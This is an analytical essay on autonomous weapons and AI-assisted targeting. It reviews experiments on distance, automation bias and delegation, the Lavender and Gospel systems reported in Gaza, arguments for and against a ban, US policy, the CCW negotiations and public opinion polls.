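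Rutchick also helped repeat the experiment for *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* by Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), which had a final sample of 205 American students. Half sat two feet from the machine, while the others watched and heard it by video link from another room. The experimenters told everyone to kill at least two of the ten ladybirds and as many more as they liked. Afterwards the students rated how upset and troubled they were, and how much they had enjoyed the task, on 9-point scales. Negative feeling averaged 5.06 in the remote group and 5.91 in the close group, a clear difference. The remote group also killed more insects, about 7.0 each against 6.4, but that difference could easily be chance.

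The earlier experiment had found the reverse, a significant difference in killing but none in feeling. The conflict is limited, since all the effects pointed the same way and an exploratory analysis of the combined data found no significant difference between the two studies' models. The new results are compatible with either no rise in killing or a moderate one. Katz and colleagues also found that students who felt less bad had killed more, and they suggest that feeling bad holds people back. But the students reported their feelings after they had finished, so it may be that those who enjoyed the task carried on with it.

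Petras's group looked for similar effects in the brain. In their shooting game, 15 people had to shoot soldiers and spare civilians. The figures appeared either right in front of them or far below. Another 15 people saw the same figures but only had to spot the soldiers. Brain recordings suggested that the shooters, but not the spotters, were less aroused and attentive when the targets were distant. Yet the shooters responded just as quickly at either distance and almost never hit the wrong person. The players were told whom to shoot, so the game could show little about restraint.

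These experiments give fair support to the claim that distance makes killing feel less bad, but only weak support to the claim that people therefore kill more. Milgram's experiments are better evidence about behaviour because his subjects believed they were hurting a person, and they obeyed more often when that person was out of sight.

### Taking advice from a machine

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission to test how far people follow a machine's judgment about killing. In each round, participants saw eight aerial images flash by, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a humanoid robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer, and had to decide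 whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible, and its opinions were in fact random.

In the first experiment, the experimenters reminded the 135 participants that mistakes could kill children. When the robot disagreed with them, participants still reversed 61.9 percent of their decisions about whether to kill. The accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1 percent before they heard the robot to 53.8 percent when it disagreed, little better than chance.

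This is strong evidence of automation bias but less clear evidence about restraint. The robot's advice led people to call off strikes as well as to order them. Participants who had first seen allies were less likely to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies, so some reluctance to kill remained despite the advice. The task was also very hard, and the people who changed their minds had rated their confidence at only about 49 out of 100. It would be sensible for someone that unsure to listen to an adviser with a decent record, but participants wrongly assumed that the robot had one, and the simulation gave them no way to check. Soldiers might do better if they had seen a system fail in training.

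Human advice can be as persuasive as a machine's. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, where the option with the fewest total deaths sacrificed all the civilians. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 48.8 percent of those with the robot and 47.6 percent of those with the human changed their answer. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the same adviser urged them to protect civilians. The groups were small, and no group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because they were asked again. Still, the similar rates make it hard to attribute the changes to the adviser being a machine, and an adviser that urged caution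 could have strengthened restraint.

Machine advice might still leave people feeling less responsible. Salatino's group studied this with military cadets who played drone operators. In the task, described in Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023), *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, five allies die if the operator leaves an enemy alone, but attacking may kill allies nearby. In the later study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI or with a cautious one. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

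The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own action, without asking about it directly. People who feel in control tend to judge the time between an action and its result as shorter. By this measure, the cadets' sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. They may therefore have felt that they caused the outcome even when they reported less responsibility for it. The reported loss of responsibility is more relevant to the moral buffer than the time judgments are.

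Operators' sense of responsibility also seems to depend on how much choice the machine leaves them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a civilian delivery drone and pick an action whenever it got into trouble. An AI removed unsafe options, leaving them with six, four, two or one. After a crash, people left with one option felt less responsible than the rest, but having two was enough to prevent this drop. Those with one option could still reject it but rarely did. An officer who may only approve or reject a target is in much the same position, and *Who is controlling whom?* warns that such overseers may become "moral scapegoats" for the machine's mistakes.

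Experiments on delegation come closest to autonomous weapons, because the person sets a task and the machine carries it out. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent were honest. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated much less than those who only set a goal, which suggests that people find it easier to ask for a result that requires lying than to order the lie directly.

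*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a similar pattern when people divide money. Those who involved an AI gave the recipient less, and generous people were more likely to involve it, perhaps because open selfishness would have troubled them more. Cheating for a small gain is very different from killing, and soldiers work under laws and orders. But a commander who tells a weapon to "clear this area" gives it a similarly vague goal. The finding is a good reason to make commanders specify what a weapon may attack.

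### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed account so far of large-scale AI-assisted targeting comes from two investigations of the war in Gaza by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Both rely mainly on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. *"A Mass Assassination Factory"* (2023) described the Gospel, software that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. *"Lavender"* (2024) described a system that recommends people. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets.

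According to the six officers in the second investigation, Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found roughly 90 percent correct, and the army then approved it for general use. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since a woman on the list was an obvious error. If a tenth of the whole list was wrong, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

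The officers also said their superiors allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior militant commanders. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man had entered his home, and the army often bombed him there at night, with his family.

One officer who had used Lavender had more trust in it than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the officer said. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This directly describes a moral buffer, and it also complicates Arkin's argument. The machine had no wish for revenge, as he predicted, but its coldness seems to have helped grieving people to kill rather than restrained them. However, this is one person's recollection, and "easier" could mean easier to bear, quicker, or less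 in need of justification.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told +972 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that its information systems are merely tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It described Lavender to the Guardian as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Outsiders can't check either version against the approval records.

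Even if the officers are right, the software explains only part of what they describe. Commanders set the civilian-harm limits and decided that striking family homes was acceptable. Under the same rules, strikes based on a list compiled entirely by hand would have killed as many bystanders each. The software's users could also still see that bystanders would die, since a source in the first investigation said that the army knew how many civilians were in each home and that "everything is intentional". Commanders also pressed for more targets, and the army could get them by lowering the score at which Lavender marked someone.

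Anger after 7 October is a third possible cause, and it would have affected officers with or without the software. It may help explain why commanders loosened the limits and why so few people objected. Nobody has a comparison that would separate its effect from the software's, such as how often the same officers approved human and machine suggestions in the same weeks.

The software's clearest effect was to increase the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said before the war that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day. Analysts working by hand could hardly have named 37,000 people in a few weeks, so without the software a permissive policy would have run out of targets much sooner. As with the cheap, accurate machines in the earlier example of error rates, the number of attacks can matter more than how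 each one is decided. The 20-second checks are the best evidence from a real war that people examine targets less carefully when a machine supplies them. But superiors permitted those checks and could have ordered slower ones.

AI's role is even less certain in the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cited press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. But by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

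## What limits do governments, institutions and the public want?

Most organisations that want to ban or restrict autonomous weapons worry mainly about human dignity, civilian deaths and who answers for mistakes, rather than the erosion of soldiers' restraint. When they do mention restraint, they usually mean that a machine would lack compassion, and only sometimes that the person using it might become less restrained.

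### Who wants a ban, and why

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur whose call for a moratorium Arkin backed, came close to arguing that autonomous weapons erode moral restraint. In his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he wrote that technology had already removed soldiers physically from the fighting, and that autonomous weapons would also detach them from the decision to kill. He thought a human should have to make that decision and bear the moral burden of the lives lost. If a machine made it, no person would have the chance to deliberate and hold back. But Heyns also granted that robots would not act from revenge or panic, and he asked, much as Asaro does, whether letting them decide whom to kill might be wrong even if they saved lives on average.

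In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They argued that compassion helps protect civilians and that a dictator could turn robots on his own people without fearing that the troops would refuse. This argument is about the absence of soldiers, so it does not depend on evidence that distance numbs them. The two groups also feared that nobody would be accountable for unlawful deaths.

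Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. The coalition's main ethical term is "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data for a machine to process. This concern is mostly about the target's dignity.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, has proposed similar rules since 2021. It would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and weapons designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Armies would have to limit how long, how widely and how often the weapons operate, keep them away from civilians, and make sure a person can step in and switch them off.

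The ICRC's reasons are partly legal. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Without knowing this, they can hardly judge whether the attack is lawful. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds gave an ethical reason in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), where she described leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm as a "moral red line" and added that nobody can hold a machine accountable. The proposal would nonetheless reduce a soldier's distance from the decision, because activating a weapon for ten minutes against tanks in an empty valley is much closer to choosing a target than releasing it over a city for a week.

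The Holy See has argued most directly that distance from killing erodes moral restraint. In his 2024 World Day of Peace message, Pope Francis wrote that controlling weapons remotely had made people less aware of the devastation those weapons cause and of their own responsibility for it, and colder in their approach to war. At the G7 summit that June, he called for an eventual ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His successor, Leo XIV, wrote in the 2026 peace message that political and military leaders were giving up responsibility as they delegated such decisions to machines. NPR reported that Leo also backed the ICRC's call for states to draft binding rules within a year. The popes offer moral teaching rather than new evidence, though Leo's concern about leaders resembles Hovd's.

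### The case against a ban

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would be unworkable and harmful. Armies add automation in small steps, often to defend against attacks too fast for people to handle, so states would struggle to agree on which weapons to forbid. Governments that cared least about the law would also be the most likely to cheat. And if the machines turned out to be more precise than soldiers, a ban would lead to deaths the machines could have prevented. Anderson and Waxman still wanted limits, and thought states should build up common standards through legal reviews of new weapons, testing and openness about their policies.

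They also answered the worry that safer wars are easier to start. They argued that refusing a technology that protects soldiers and civilians, in order to make leaders hesitate, uses those people's lives as a means of pressuring leaders. This argument is weaker if cheap weapons lead to more attacks, because a limit might then protect more people than it endangers.

In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher distinguished whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether a particular use of it is unlawful, which they thought Human Rights Watch had confused. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a lawful target, or if it is of a kind that causes needless suffering. Otherwise the law forbids only particular uses of it. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell a farmer from a fighter would be unlawful in a village but might be lawful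 in the open desert or against warships at sea. People could also make much of the proportionality judgment in advance by setting cautious limits on civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher added that because the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, a commander might have to use an autonomous weapon if it would spare more civilians, and a ban would take that option away.

This is a persuasive argument that the weapons can be lawful. But it depends on commanders setting the limits conscientiously and respecting them under pressure, and critics who fear an erosion of restraint doubt that they will. The law already forbids reckless attacks, yet the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described suggest that a process can formally include a human decision and still involve little care.

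### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. A person can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. So an officer could comply by sending an autonomous weapon against a column of tanks without approving the attack on each tank.

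The directive's main requirements are more specific:

- Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for further instructions.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and there must be clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off.
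- Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles from sudden attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need.

None of this bans autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment and added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to help with reviews. The revised text was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement to supply the Pentagon. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, so what officials count as "appropriate" may soon matter more.

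The directive's stated purpose is to prevent failures that lead to unintended attacks. Its rules on training and controls might also reduce automation bias. But an operator could meet every requirement and still feel no reluctance about intended attacks.

### The talks in Geneva

The CCW regulates weapons through separate protocols, each binding only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, but the parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003. Their talks on autonomous weapons began with informal meetings of experts, which they agreed to in 2013 and held in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts followed. In 2023 the parties asked it to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated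 Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

States have also disagreed over procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia would confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting only if the parties restricted observers, so they met informally.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Diplomats told Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the United States and Russia had proposed changes and deletions shortly before. Under the adopted report, as summarised in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), states should operate the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They should also guard against automation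 bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The passage on automation bias is the most relevant to soldiers' restraint. The ICRC complained that the experts had merely restated general principles of law, without agreeing on what to prohibit.

By then more than 70 states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this work, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority to act, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on "an instrument". Nine states, including China, abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A weaker resolution had received 156 votes the year before.

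States came to the CCW's review conference in November with very different plans. One came from seven countries: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Another came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee dealing with the issue. 日本時事新聞 compared the plans with the conference's final document:

| Plan | What states would draft | Deadline | Meeting days |
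|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in wording through the last night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the parties had dropped the prohibitions and restrictions, and they finally agreed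 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but 日本時事新聞 also describes a final document with no commitment to negotiate.

Under that document, the experts will set out how existing law applies to the weapons and consider whether states need to develop that law further. They will then recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. They meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement". The experts now have to write the instrument itself, not just its elements, which is some progress, but any one state can still block the result.

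Some 100 states, the largest bloc, want binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The United States prefers guidelines, because states could apply them at once and revise them as technology changes. It also argues that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Le Poidevin reported that Russia, India and Turkey share its view that existing law is enough. The dispute among these governments is mostly about law, control and military advantage, and has had little to do with whether soldiers lose their restraint.

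Britain, France and Germany are neither simply for nor simply against rules on autonomous weapons. Two EU diplomats told Politico, whose account Stanciuc relays, that Britain had resisted binding rules alongside the United States, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. None of the three voted against the October resolution. This is consistent with the diplomats' accounts, because the resolution called for an instrument without saying that it had to be binding. In 2022, France and Germany had joined five other European countries in proposing to outlaw autonomous weapons that operate wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest.

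The ICRC renewed its call for a treaty as soon as the conference ended. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Some campaigners now want to negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state would have a veto, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The main military powers would probably not join such a treaty, and members can leave when they feel threatened, as five states bordering Russia or Belarus moved to leave the mine treaty in 2025. The treaty could still bind its members and make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere.

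### What people tell pollsters

In late 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries about using lethal autonomous weapons in war, after explaining how these differ from drones that people control. Sixty-one percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favour. When Ipsos asked the opponents why, 66 percent raised the objection about dignity, saying that machines should not be allowed to kill because this would cross a moral line, and 53 percent raised the objection about responsibility, saying that the weapons would be unaccountable.

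Survey answers depend heavily on what the question mentions. In two experiments for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. In a 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. "Control" could mean a total ban or very little, so the poll is weak evidence of which limits people want.

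Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was rated least appropriate in every country. However, moral opposition to letting machines kill did little to predict people's views of military AI in general. People who saw AI as good for society or were more willing to use military force were more supportive. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind.

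The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have far more experience of such weapons. All these polls asked members of the public for their opinions, but someone who tells a pollster that machines should never kill might still approve targets hastily under orders.
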